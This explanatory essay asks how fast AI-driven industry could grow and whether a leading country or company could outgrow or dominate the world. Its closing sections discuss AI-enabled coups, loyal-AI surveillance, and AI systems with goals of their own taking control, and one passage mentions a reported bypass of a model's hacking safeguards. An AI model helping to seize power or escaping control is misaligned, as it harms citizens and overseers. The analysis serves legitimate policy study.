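Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and the textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip factories. Lee's reason is that thousands of people in Taiwan each know things like which settings stop a particular machine from malfunctioning.

Undocumented details of a manufacturing process can delay production for years, as happened with a material code-named Fogbank, used in American nuclear warheads. The United States stopped making it around 1989. When the government wanted more in the 2000s, engineers built a new plant and followed the old process, but the product didn't work properly. They took years to discover that the original process had depended on an impurity in one of the ingredients. The earlier workers hadn't known that the impurity mattered, so they couldn't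 have written that down.

Cotra replies that companies will train AI on the most valuable of these tasks because automating them is profitable, and that more capable AI will get better at learning an unfamiliar job by trying it. Both points are reasonable, but trial and error is slow in a chip factory. Greater intelligence has diminishing returns there because, although it can reduce the number of trials, it can't discover an impurity that nobody has measured.

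The thought experiment is a fair test of self-sufficient AI but a harsh test of the build-up, because the experts would still be there then. They could wear cameras while they worked and explain what they were doing. If they refused, their knowledge would give them real bargaining power, at least until AI had worked out what they knew.

### Weak links

Many economists expect slow growth for a more general reason. If production needs many different tasks and one can't easily replace another, the slowest task limits total output. Doubling the supply of bricks doesn't produce twice as many houses if the number of roofers stays the same.

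Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, economists at Stanford, study this effect in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). They estimate how much automation contributed to past American growth and use the results to model future growth. Automation speeds up growth in their model, but very slowly. Output is only 4% higher in 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and 19% higher in 2060. Machines improve quickly and take over more tasks, but the tasks that people still do limit how fast output grows.

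These numbers don't carry over easily to the period after a software intelligence explosion. Jones and Tonetti base the pace of automation on the past, when no machine could learn a new job the way a person can. They also measure the output of the whole economy, including services such as nursing, whose slow growth wouldn't hold back the production of robots. The weak links that matter for material power are those inside heavy industry.

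In an earlier and more mixed review, *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu assess nine arguments that AI won't speed up economic growth roughly tenfold. They think most of these arguments are unlikely to be decisive, and that such growth is plausible if AI can replace human labour broadly. But they think no one should be very confident of it, partly because physical bottlenecks and regulation are hard to judge.

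The main reply to the weak-link argument is Binder's estimate of 20-fold growth when people still have to do one task in twenty. It grants the economists their worst case, in which no amount of machinery can make up for a missing worker. In return, it assumes that everyone who loses a job to a machine can do the remaining task. Suppose the task needs a share h of all workers at the start, and a fraction m of the others can learn it. Production can then grow by a factor of

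(h + m(1 − h)) / h

With h at 5%, the result depends almost entirely on m.

| Freed workers who can do the remaining task | Growth before labour runs short |
|---|---|
| All | 20-fold |
| Half | 10.5-fold |
| One in ten | 2.9-fold |
| One in a hundred | 1.2-fold |

For a rare skill such as aligning the optics of a chip-printing machine, one in a hundred may be optimistic, and the shortage would begin before output had doubled once. AI instructors could raise m, but some skills take months of practice as well as good advice.

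The arithmetic also fails when the work is scattered. Lee gives the example of a mine in Chile, where somebody has to be on site to do the job the robot can't. Suppose a mine employs 100 people and machines take over 99% of each job. The remaining work adds up to one full-time post. But if it comes up at unpredictable times, the mine needs someone there day and night, which takes at least four people, and more if the tasks need different skills. The labour saving is then 25-fold at most, not 100-fold. The problem is worse for work on telephone poles or in crawl spaces, because each site needs a worker only occasionally and most of the worker's time goes on travel.

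But Lee also expects companies to automate 95 to 99% of a job and hire a person for the rest. If that happened throughout heavy industry and enough people could do the remaining work, production could grow 20- to 100-fold with humans still essential. The build-up could therefore be far advanced decades before AI was self-sufficient. For it to take decades, reaching 95% automation would also have to take decades, or the last 5% would have to consist mainly of rare skills.

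### How fast can an energy supply copy itself?

At the other extreme, some researchers ask what physics would allow if engineers stopped using today's designs. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4* looks at energy, which everything else needs. Its central quantity is the energy payback time, or how long a power source takes to produce the energy used to make it. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 a day, its payback time is ten days, and an economy that runs on such panels can't grow by more than about 10% a day.

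Today's large solar installations take about a year to generate as much energy as it took to build them. Most of a panel's mass helps it survive decades outdoors, but that durability would be wasted in an economy that doubled every few months. Binder therefore designs a panel to last one year. It is a plastic film weighing about 100 grams per square metre, much like the sheeting farmers spread over soil, with a layer a thousandth of a millimetre thick of light-absorbing crystals called perovskites. Robots would unroll it and staple it to the ground. Batteries that store energy by turning iron ore into iron would supply power at night.

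With storage and 1,000 kilometres of power lines, the payback time is about ten days, which by itself would allow the system to double in a week. Including the energy needed to build the smelters and factories raises the doubling time to 13 days, and construction and processing time raise it to 16. For a range of designs, the limit on doubling time stays between about ten days and a month, even if materials spend up to 12 days in transit at each step.

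These figures are limits on growth, not forecasts. They assume decades of engineering progress, much of which a software intelligence explosion might supply quickly. Binder's battery needs a catalyst that lasts a year, but researchers have shown it working for only hundreds of hours. He used the AI model Claude to work out the lightest plant for each step, and nobody has built those plants. Known reserves of iodine and caesium would also run out after a few doublings of the world's power supply, although seawater contains more iodine and other designs might avoid caesium.

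Rapid growth in energy supply wouldn't be enough to make the whole economy double in weeks. Binder calculates that, with today's production methods but without the costs of employing people, completely free energy would shorten the economy's doubling time only from about seven months to five and a half. Machine tools and steel would then be the main limits on growth. He thinks robots, vehicles and chips might limit growth more than energy does, because their supply chains are much longer, but he has no comparable physical estimate for them. Doubling in weeks is therefore well supported for solar power but much less so for the factories that would use it.

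### Flies, rats and small machines

Living things show that complicated machines can reproduce quickly. With plenty of food, a population of fruit flies can double in two or three days, and a population of Norway rats in about six or seven weeks. A rat has muscles, eyes, sensitive paws and a brain to control them, and it repairs its own cuts. The laws of physics therefore allow something as intricate as a robot to copy itself in less than two months.

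Smaller machines can work faster. If every part of a machine is a tenth the size but moves at the same speed, each movement takes a tenth of the time, so the machine can process its own weight in material ten times as fast. This is one reason flies reproduce faster than rats, and bacteria faster than flies.

But flies and rats eat food that other organisms have already made, so they are more like factories that receive finished motors and circuit boards than like an economy that starts from raw materials. Plants and algae start from air, water and sunlight. A reader of Forethought's note on the industrial explosion cites duckweed, a tiny floating plant that can double in a couple of days, as evidence that solar panels needn't take a year to generate as much energy as was used to make them. The fastest algae double every couple of hours. Binder notes, however, that algae can't generate electricity,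 hold up a large structure or send energy over long distances. An economy would still need another way to make steel, cables and weapons.

An artificial system might grow as fast as living things do while making more useful products. In *Nanosystems* (1992), the engineer Eric Drexler calculated that machines with molecular parts could assemble a one-kilogram object in under three hours. Nobody has built such a system, or shown that one is impossible. Even if someone builds one, moving energy across a country and storing it overnight will still take cables and batteries. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4*, a nanotechnological energy system would therefore take weeks to double. It might double in several days if the machines could do all their work where the sunlight fell.

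### Could superintelligence reach nanotechnology in three months?

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, thinks superintelligence might skip most of the ordinary build-up. He considers it entirely plausible that a large group of superintelligent AIs could design and build self-replicating nanobots in less than three months, and puts the chance between 5% and 50%. In his account, the AIs would first improve until they were far beyond human scientists. They would then work out the theory and run the most informative experiments in parallel, perhaps in thousands of laboratories hired by their company. A researcher arguing against a very fast build-up agreed that the chance was above 5%.

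Cotra also takes this route seriously. She imagines AI directing people and robots in biology laboratories until they produce tiny, partly biological machines. Lee suspects that building such machines would need a new kind of technology that might take decades to develop. He compares the problem to flight, where engineers can build airliners but still can't build a bird that lands on a branch.

Each experiment would be much faster than building a factory, but would still take days or weeks. To test a new protein today, a laboratory usually orders the DNA for it, puts the DNA into bacteria, and purifies and measures the protein they make. One round takes about two or three weeks, so three months allows for four to six rounds. A laboratory that printed its own DNA and made proteins without living cells might finish a round in a few days, which would allow for 20 or more rounds in the same period.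 Thousands of laboratories can test many more designs in each round, but they can't start the next round until they have the results of the last.

Attempts to build simple cells suggest that surprises are common. In 2010 researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute put a synthetic genome of about a million letters into a bacterium. They had copied nearly all of it from nature, yet one missing letter in an essential gene at first stopped the cell from working and delayed them by weeks. Six years later the institute produced a stripped-down cell with only 473 genes. Its first designs, based on what biologists knew, had failed, and the researchers still couldn't say what 149 of the genes in the working version did.

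Superintelligence would make fewer mistakes and learn more from each one. AI has already replaced a lot of slow laboratory work on the shapes of proteins. But DeepMind's AlphaFold learned to predict those shapes from well over 100,000 structures that scientists had spent about 50 years measuring. No such collection exists for artificial replicators, though living cells are a rich source of examples. The hardest step may be making the first replicator, because the tools that could build it easily don't exist yet and are what it is supposed to make.

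Once a replicator works, it still has to multiply. Growing from the mass of a bacterium, about a trillionth of a gram, to a million tonnes takes 80 doublings. That would take a little over three days at one doubling an hour, or 80 days at one a day, which is nearly all of Kokotajlo's three months. Somebody would also have to supply the replicators with food and energy throughout, on an enormous scale by the end.

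If the AIs are as capable as Kokotajlo supposes, a little over 5% is a reasonable estimate of the chance of meeting a three-month deadline. A chance near 50% would require the experiments to go well almost every time. The chance would be a good deal higher over two years, which would allow dozens of rounds even at today's pace. An ordinary industrial build-up would probably take more than two years to double for the first time, so this route could cut the second window short even if it misses Kokotajlo's deadline by a wide margin.

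### What would show who is right?

Lee would change his mind if the number of humanoid robots rose rapidly, even if they weren't very good. He expects companies to prefer specialised machines with a human helper, so he would take fast progress in robotics without many humanoid sales as a sign that people will remain essential. Cotra disagrees about that sign. She cares less about what the robots look like than about whether machines of any kind are taking over more tasks in chip factories and power stations. She also wants to know whether anyone could build an excellent robot hand for $100 million. If so, the price would probably fall as production grew, but if nobody knows how, the wait could be much longer.

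| What to watch | Points to decades | Points to a few years or less |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid robots | Few sales outside research and entertainment; frequent returns to the factory | Rapid growth in ordinary jobs; cheap repairs on site |
| Robot hands | Even very expensive ones can't work by feel | Good hands exist and their price is falling |
| Chip factories and power stations | Staff per unit of output hardly changes | Staff per unit of output falls every year |
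| Tasks left to people | Years of training, or work spread over many remote sites | A beginner with an earpiece can do them within days |
| Lightweight solar film | Fails after a few months outdoors | Lasts a year and pays back its energy within weeks |
| New molecular machines | Each one takes many rounds of experiments | AI designs usually work at the first or second attempt |

Outsiders could follow most of these signs through sales figures, job numbers and satellite images. Progress on molecular machines would be much harder to track, because the important results could come from a few laboratories whose owner would have strong reasons to keep them secret.

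## Would those without the best AI catch up or fall further behind?

A lead of a few months creates a larger gap in output the faster the economy grows. Suppose two economies follow the same path, but one starts L months later. If output doubles every D months, the leader produces 2^(L/D) times as much as the follower. With a six-month lead, it produces 1.4 times as much if output doubles every year, 4 times as much if it doubles every three months, and 64 times as much if it doubles every month.

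| Time for output to double | 3-month lead | 6-month lead | 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1.04 | 1.07 | 1.15 |
| 1 year | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2 |
| 3 months | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 1 month | 8 | 64 | 4,096 |

The top row applies at the start of the build-up. If the first doubling takes about five years, a country that begins six months early is only about 7% ahead. Robots and machine tools double much sooner than the whole economy, so its lead in those would grow sooner.

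Present leads in AI are roughly six months. Researchers often measure them by comparing the best closed models with the best open-weight ones, which anyone can download. Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months on its index of overall capability. *How far behind are open models?* finds a gap of four to six months on public tests, but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a gap of four to seven months on hacking tasks, down from six to ten. These figures cover only released models. A company in the middle of a software explosion might keep its best models to itself, so its real lead could be longer.

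### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Davidson asks in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) whether a country could gain a decisive strategic advantage through economic growth alone. He calls the essay speculative and sets aside the possibility that other countries would use force to stop that growth.

If all countries grow at the same steady rate, their relative sizes never change. The leader pulls away only if larger economies grow faster. Davidson expects this after AGI because an economy could then turn its output into more labour, in the form of robots and chips, and improve its technology as it expanded. In the simplest version, the growth rate is proportional to output:

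dY/dt = kY², which gives Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Suppose one country starts with an output of 150 and grows at 3% a year, while another starts with 100 and grows at 2%.

| Year | Larger country | Smaller country | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 100 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 375 | 167 | 2.3 |
| 30 | 1,500 | 250 | 6 |
| 32 | 3,750 | 278 | 13.5 |

The smaller country is always about 17 years behind, but the amount of growth in a 17-year period keeps increasing. The formula gives infinite output soon after year 33, so it can only describe the period before physical limits slow growth. The formula also depends on technology improving. In Binder's model, where technology stays fixed, growth settles at a constant rate and a fourfold lead remains fourfold.

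Trade among other countries makes it harder for one country to outgrow the rest of the world. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If every country got the new technology at once and the others traded freely among themselves, they would form the larger economy and outgrow the United States. A country therefore needs more than half of world output before it can stop trading with the rest and still outgrow them.

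Davidson thinks the leader in AI could plausibly come to produce most of the world's output. Britain's share of world output rose from 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900. If American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the United States would produce about 73% of the total, and the same growth would give China two-thirds. The comparison is weak, since Britain took four centuries and started from a very small share.

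An alliance could reach the threshold more easily. By Davidson's figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together produce just over half of world output, but only about 35% without the EU. GDP also overstates American industrial capacity, because so much of US output is services. China generates about a third of the world's electricity and makes more than half of its steel, compared with about a seventh of the electricity and 4% of the steel for the United States.

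No country makes everything it needs, so cutting off trade would reduce output. Davidson supposes that output everywhere falls to a third of its previous level. A leader with more than half of world output would still have more than half afterwards, and could regain the lost output in 1.6 doublings. That would take 19 months if output doubled yearly and 11 days if it doubled weekly. The leader could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw to negotiate better terms. But the losses would probably be unequal. A country that lost access to Dutch chip-printing machines and Taiwanese fabs might suffer more than the countries that kept them.

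Members of a winning alliance might also fear being left behind next. If 51 people out of 100 can form a bloc and leave the other 49 behind, then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the other 25. But Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold an alliance together, and a single country has a government that can stop its regions from breaking away.

Economic dominance might not bring military dominance. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment pointed out to Davidson that the American economy is 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet nuclear weapons protect both from American control. Davidson agreed that the essay had overlooked this. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, he and MacAskill discuss why twice a rival's GDP could mean a 30-year technological lead, enough for military dominance. This reasoning works if economies double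 every 30 years mainly by inventing things. An automated economy could also double by copying its factories, which would give it twice as many weapons but not better ones.

### Could the leader keep its technology to itself?

Davidson finds technological diffusion the most convincing objection. Japan, South Korea and China grew much faster than the United States for decades after the Second World War, partly because they could adopt technology others had developed. AI developers copy each other too. OpenAI's 2024 announcement of its o1 reasoning model included a graph showing that the model did better when it spent more computing power on each answer. Davidson thinks the announcement alone made similar models much easier to build. Customers can also train their own AI on a model's answers, or take apart a robot they have bought to learn how it works.

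Blocking all this would require a government to forbid sales that make its own country richer. A company that sells robots abroad keeps all the revenue but bears little of the loss when the buyers learn to make their own. Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely version is an American-led bloc that extends today's controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power might also try.

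In June 2026 the US government showed how quickly it could cut off foreigners' access to AI models. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn 2026) reports that the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to its new Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic said it had no choice but to switch the models off for everyone, and did so that evening. Officials were worried about a way to bypass the safeguards on the models' hacking abilities, not about economic competition.

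Two weeks after imposing the ban, the department exempted certain trusted partners for Mythos 5, and general access began returning on 1 July, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026). In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown considers the legal basis novel, because the department had long held that using software remotely doesn't count as an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued. A government that wanted to keep such a ban for years would need firmer legal authority and a way to exclude foreigners without cutting off its own citizens. American policy has mostly favoured selling the technology abroad. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (January 2026) describes a strategy of dominance through technology exports.

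Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argues that one AI project could pull far ahead even if the rest of the world made more discoveries. In his model, each project can use everything that others publish plus its own private ideas. The project with the most private ideas therefore has the most ideas overall, and its lead grows. He expects leaks and spying to continue at a human pace while technology advances 10 to 100 times faster. Even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union did not test its first atomic bomb until four years after the United States. Kokotajlo thinks an entire economy leaks far more than an AI project would. Britain, for example, failed to keep its early industrial technology to itself. Samuel Slater, who had worked in an English cotton mill, memorised how the machines worked, sailed to America in 1789 and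 had a mill running in Rhode Island by the end of 1790.

Kokotajlo later found that in this argument he had mistaken a lead in ideas for a lead in time. Suppose the leader has 50 private ideas and a follower gains 100 ideas a year, mostly from published work. The follower needs six months to reach the leader's present position. If everyone's research becomes ten times as fast, the follower needs only about 18 days, so the leader must collect private ideas ten times as fast to stay six months ahead. Kokotajlo concluded that when many projects accelerate together, none of them is likely to gain a decisive advantage. The correction matters less in a war, where the leader would still have 50 ideas that its enemy lacked.

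Davidson's main reason to expect diffusion is that most of the world's factories, workers and raw materials are outside the United States. American AI companies would earn the most by combining their systems with those resources, for example by having AI instruct workers in a German factory on how to build robots. The robots would be in Germany, and so would the next generation they built. But one reader of the essay argued that people wouldn't be able to work out how a superintelligent AI's designs functioned, or would do so only after the designs were obsolete. In that case, German firms would need good AI of their own to learn much from the machines in their factories.

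### Davidson and Kokotajlo on the follower's chances

Davidson and Kokotajlo debated this in the comments on the essay. Kokotajlo first argued that if the leader's technology advanced at 100 times the normal pace, foreign engineers would still need months to take a new product apart, understand it and build their own version. He added that spies would have less to steal, because no human at the leading project would know the important secrets.

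Davidson replied that AI would speed up copying at least as much as invention, since a copier does similar work but starts with extra clues. He agreed that spying would decline, but thought published work and products on sale spread more technology than spies do.

Kokotajlo then realised that they had different situations in mind. Davidson assumed that Europe could rent American AI or use Chinese AI a few months behind it, while Kokotajlo assumed that only one country had superintelligence. In Kokotajlo's *AI 2027* scenario, when AI has made algorithmic research 100 times faster, the AI of a project six months behind still can't match the best human researchers.

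Davidson conceded that, by his estimate, a six-month lead in such an explosion would mean about a millionfold difference in effective compute. That might be like having 1,000 times as many researchers, each much smarter and thinking four times as fast. Germany might then be unable to catch up by using Chinese AI to copy. But a software explosion has to level off at some point, and followers would soon after have AI about as good as the leader's. If the industrial build-up still had years to go, they would have time to catch up.

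Kokotajlo accepted that conclusion if the two phases happened one after the other. In that case, followers would be further behind the leader than at the start, but not obsolete. But he expected the phases to overlap, with the leader converting factories during the software phase and selling software, drugs and films to pay for minerals. By the time a rival's AI was nearly as good, the leader would have more than half of the industry that mattered for further growth. He thought even Israel could do this with a six-month lead, if nobody attacked or blockaded it.

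Both men therefore agree that the outcome depends on how quickly industry expands after the software explosion. Davidson granted that a leader could outgrow the world if it had more than half of the useful physical capital within six months of the explosion's end. Kokotajlo granted that followers could catch up, or nearly catch up, if industry took many years to expand. They disagree about how fast physical capital would double.

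The table shows how fast the leader's capital would have to double to match everyone else's before its lead ran out, assuming the rest of the world doesn't grow in the meantime. It uses shares of GDP as a rough guide to shares of capital.

| Leader | Growth needed | Doubling time with a 6-month lead | Doubling time with a 2-year lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 25% of the world | 3-fold | 3.8 months | 15 months |
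| China, 20% | 4-fold | 3 months | 12 months |
| Israel, about 0.5% | About 200-fold | 24 days | 3 months |
| A company with $1 trillion out of $400 trillion | About 400-fold | 3 weeks | Under 3 months |

The estimates of an ordinary build-up support Davidson's view. An automated sector that received 13% of American GDP would produce only about 2.5% as much as the old economy after six months. For Kokotajlo to be right, the leader would need either much faster technology, such as the self-replicating nanobots he considers possible within three months, or a lead of several years, which it might get by sabotaging rival AI projects. Davidson considers sabotage Kokotajlo's strongest argument, because followers can't use the years of construction to catch up if the leader stops them from building good AI.

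The last row comes from Davidson's calculation for a single AI company. A company could coordinate its own sales more easily than a country could, so it would have less trouble preventing diffusion. Davidson generously assumes the company has $1 trillion of physical capital and nine more months before a competitor catches up in AI. If its capital doubled every month, the company would finish with $512 trillion, more than the $400 trillion in the rest of the world.

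The company has to overtake the rest of the world before its competitors get equal AI, because whoever produces more also learns more from production. If the rest of the world still had more capital by then, its next doubling would give it more experience than the company had, and so better technology. Davidson considers such a takeover unlikely but possible. He became somewhat less sceptical after deciding that the nine months should start at the end of the software explosion, when the company's AI would be much better than the first AGI. The company would also need its government to let it acquire most of the world's industry.

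### What the leader still has to buy

ASML and TSMC are in the strongest bargaining position because nobody else can do what they do at the same scale. Davidson supposes that the leader's AI could help ASML design a much better chip-printing machine. ASML could wait six months and make the deal with the leader's closest rival instead. ASML would lose some sales by waiting, but the leader would lose its entire lead, so ASML could ask for a large share of the profit.

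Kokotajlo expects the leader to find a way around ASML. The leader could steal the company's designs by hacking, buy the company, hire away its staff or pay its suppliers to sell to the leader instead. Davidson doubts that hacking would work, because such companies already keep important data in people's heads and on machines without an internet connection. Buying from the suppliers would still take many months, since ASML's factories contain years of their output. Other parts of the chip supply chain have near-monopolies too.

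Governments limit how freely ASML could use this position. The Netherlands, under American pressure, has never allowed it to ship an EUV machine to China. ASML also gets the machines' light source from its subsidiary in San Diego, where American export law applies. ASML could therefore turn to a second American company, but probably not to a Chinese one. TSMC could hurt the leader sooner than ASML could. If TSMC stopped shipments, the leader would stop receiving advanced chips within months, whereas a fab that already has EUV machines can keep running without new ones as long as it can get parts and repairs.

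Owners of ordinary factories and ores have less power because the leader can go to someone else. A copper mine in Chile competes with mines in Peru and the Congo. Where one country dominates a material, its government has much more power. China refines around 90% of the world's rare earths. In April 2025 it began requiring licences to export seven of them, including dysprosium, and within weeks a shortage of rare-earth magnets forced Ford to close a Chicago car plant for several days. Refineries elsewhere would take years to build, so this pressure could last through much of the first doubling.

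Davidson also expects host governments to tax the new industry. If most manufacturing took place outside the United States, other governments could tax well over a quarter of world output. Factories are hard to move once built. In 1971, the economist Raymond Vernon described how foreign mining companies lost bargaining power after paying for a mine, and how host governments then demanded a larger share.

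An automated factory gives its host country less power than a mine does, because the machines may need AI that runs in another country. The June 2026 ban shows how suddenly foreign users can lose access. The AI company could also charge fees so high that the factory had little taxable profit left, though the host government could respond by taxing the fees. The host would also benefit if several companies offered similar AI, because German factory owners could then choose between them and might keep most of the gains from trade. However, one of Davidson's readers expected superintelligent sellers to cooperate to keep prices high.

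Kokotajlo agrees that other countries could raise a lot of money from taxes and payments for materials, but he doubts that it would buy them anything decisive, because the leader could keep its best AI and machines and sell only inferior ones. He compares the leader's factories abroad to the mines, plantations and railways that Europeans built in their colonies. Those were on African and Indian soil, and much of the trade was peaceful, but the people who lived there didn't control them. The comparison applies best to countries that couldn't defend themselves, and less well to Germany or Japan, which have capable governments, engineers and powerful allies.

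Manual workers would have most power in the early years. Binder thinks it plausible that the investment boom would bring more people into factories at first. American coal miners were in a similar position in 1943, when about half a million went on strike during the war. The government took over the mines, and Congress passed a law against such strikes, but the miners still won higher pay because nobody else could dig the coal.

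Robots would erode workers' bargaining power within a few years. Manufacturing, construction and mining employ about 23 million Americans. About six million robots working around the clock could match their hours, and in Binder's model for *The AI industrial explosion, part 2*, the number of robots passes six million by the fourth year. A real build-up would probably take a year or two longer, and older plants would need human repair crews for longer still. People with rare skills, such as the technicians who maintain chip-making machines, could therefore keep their bargaining power longer than most factory workers.

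### States that don't need their citizens

The same machines would make governments less dependent on their own people. Rulers have always needed taxpayers and soldiers, and Binder argues that this need has supported political accountability. Governments that live on oil money can already ignore their citizens, and often do. With full automation, any state could do the same, because it could raise money from machines and defend itself with machine-built drones.

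Automation would also change the ranking of countries. A small population would no longer limit a country's industry or army, and many countries have enough raw materials for a far larger industrial base. A country without the best AI, such as Australia or Saudi Arabia, has plenty of land, sunlight and minerals but few workers, and could become a major power if it got the robots.

Evidence from oil states is mixed on whether oil wealth weakens democracy. Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth tends to hinder democracy. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and found in 2011 that growing dependence on oil and minerals didn't make them more authoritarian. Courts, elections and habits can evidently survive long after a government stops needing its citizens'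 taxes. But even oil states need people to staff their armies and ministries, and an automated state might not.

Citizens would lose influence over the government in stages. Their taxes could matter less almost immediately. The US government gets more than four-fifths of its revenue from personal income and payroll taxes, and AI that replaced office workers would reduce both before anyone had built many robots. The government would then have to depend on AI companies and other owners of capital for revenue. Officials and analysts could also become replaceable during the software phase. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Kokotajlo says that "whoever controls all the AIs does not need humans". If a handful of companies each run millions of copies of their smartest models, he argues, about ten artificial minds could end up deciding almost everything.

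Governments would stop depending on their people for decisions long before they stopped depending on them for physical work. Until robots could run power stations, ports and arms factories, a government that ignored its people could still face a general strike. On Binder's timings, with some allowance for delays, this dependence on workers would fade roughly five to ten years after the build-up began. He also estimates that machines could give everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American within a decade or so of full automation. Governments would thus become rich enough to provide generously for everyone at about the time they stopped needing their citizens' work, so citizens who wanted a guaranteed share would do better to secure it before then.

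### Resources in space

Davidson also argues that, because less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth, a country that controlled most of the rest would have vastly more power than all the others combined. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists races for resources in space among the problems that could lead to hard-to-reverse decisions.

On Earth, a technological lead may be temporary. If a country grew to 90% of world output because its technology was better, its growth would slow as it approached the limits of technology. The others would eventually reach the same limits and catch up. But if the leader claimed the resources of the solar system while it was ahead, the others would have no resources left there to help them catch up. Davidson thinks this could make an existing lead permanent even if each country took only a share in proportion to its output.

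He leaves open whether a country with, say, 60% of world output could take far more than 60% of space. A head start in using a limited supply of material could have that effect without any fighting. Suppose two countries launch identical self-copying factories, one of them two years before the other, and the factories double every year until they have used up all the available material. Once both have launched, the earlier country has four times as many factories, so it finishes with 80% of the material. If the factories double every month and the lead is six months, the ratio is 64 to 1 and the earlier country gets over 98%. The later country might foresee this and attack the first factories, or demand an agreement before the launch.

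The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars countries from claiming territory on the Moon or other celestial bodies. It doesn't clearly settle who owns material extracted there, and since 2015 American law has allowed companies to keep what they mine. No country has yet built a factory in space that can copy itself, so governments still have time to agree on how to divide these resources. They would probably find it easier to agree before anyone knows which country will launch first.

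## Could control be made durable before the factories exist?

Industrial bottlenecks keep power contestable only if lasting control requires things nobody has built yet, beyond today's armies, data centres and payment systems.

### What lasting control needs

Finnveden and colleagues argue that an institution could last for millions of years if it preserved its goals exactly, had AI that faithfully carried them out, and could defeat anyone who tried to stop it.

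Written rules preserve goals badly, because later readers disagree about what the words mean. An institution could instead store a complete AI system and ask it to judge cases the founders never thought of. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) takes up about two terabytes and fits on an ordinary hard drive. The institution could keep copies on several continents, compare them regularly and replace any that differed from the rest.

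An AI in use has to keep learning, and learning might change its values. For important decisions, Finnveden and colleagues suggest starting a fresh copy of the original AI and telling it only the facts it needs. Many copies with different experiences could also vote. If each of 11 copies had a 5% chance of giving the wrong answer, and their mistakes were independent, the majority would be wrong about six times in a million. But voting doesn't help if all the copies have the same flaw from training.

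Loyal AI would do more for a ruler than a longer life would. Anders Sandberg, a researcher on the long-term future, calculated that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing. AI officials that nobody could bribe or frighten would also protect against coups and revolts. But nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI reliably loyal. Finnveden and colleagues suspect that researchers could solve this problem with enough time and effort, but are less sure of that than of the rest of their argument. If nobody solved it, AI systems with goals of their own might take control instead.

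Stored goals and loyal AI require research and computing, but not new mines or power stations. A software intelligence explosion would supply the research, and existing chips would last long enough to supply the computing. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips in 2024, faulty chips and chip memory interrupted the work about 220 times in 54 days, equivalent to about 9% of the chips failing each year. At that rate, half would still work after seven years, even if nobody could repair or replace them.

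Defeating opponents could require much more industry than keeping control once dominant. A dominant institution could have a loyal AI watch each person constantly, though Finnveden and colleagues think much less would probably be enough. If an eight-chip server can run about 30 human-level AIs, which is Binder's figure, watching 340 million Americans this way would take about 90 million chips. That is about seven years of world production if production starts at five million chips a year and grows by 30% a year.

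Surveillance could get cheaper without new factories. People say roughly 16,000 words a day, or about 21,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Reading everything Americans say would take about seven trillion tokens a day, a sixth of the daily volume Google reported processing in October 2025. Most people already carry a microphone in their phone. But the state would still need people or machines to arrest anyone.

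Foreign rivals may be the hardest opponents to remove. Holden Karnofsky, a cofounder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues in *Weak point in “most important century”* that technology could end most of what has kept societies changing, such as ageing and governments' limited ability to monitor people. But a government with complete control at home could still face attack from abroad. Karnofsky thinks this threat might end if one country gained a huge technological lead, if the major powers divided up space between them, or if settlements in space proved easier to defend than to attack.

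### Routes that use what already exists

| Route | Physical assets needed | Do they exist in 2026? | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking over a state from within | Government offices, police, data centres | Yes, but people still do most of the work | Officials who refuse, courts, AI trained to refuse illegal orders |
| Taking over armed forces | Weapons that follow commands from software | Partly | Crews who refuse, separate chains of command |
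| Hacking | Computers and network connections | Yes | Software fixes, offline systems, manual controls |
| Persuasion and money | Data centres, phones, bank accounts | Yes | Competing messages, frozen accounts |
| Supplying the AI that everyone relies on | Data centres and the customers' own equipment | Yes, though reliance is still growing | Several suppliers, inspections, practice at working without AI |

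### Taking over a state from within

Plotters have always needed help from people who could refuse. In August 1991 the Soviet defence minister, the head of the KGB and other senior officials tried to seize power in Moscow. They had tanks in the streets, but commanders of elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this safeguard by doing the work of soldiers and officials. Davidson described three forms of the threat in an interview with Wiblin (2025), *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group*. Plotters could turn existing armed forces against the government, a private group could build its own AI-controlled force, or an elected leader could use AI to dismantle the checks on their power. Of these, only building a private force would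 require much new production.

An elected leader would find it easiest to begin seizing control. Today, a president who wanted to prosecute opponents on false charges would need prosecutors, investigators and clerks, any of whom might resign or talk to a journalist. If AI did their work and obeyed only the president, the plan might need only a handful of people. The study's proposed safeguards include training AI to refuse to help with coups and giving several institutions access to the most capable systems, so that one office can't monopolise them.

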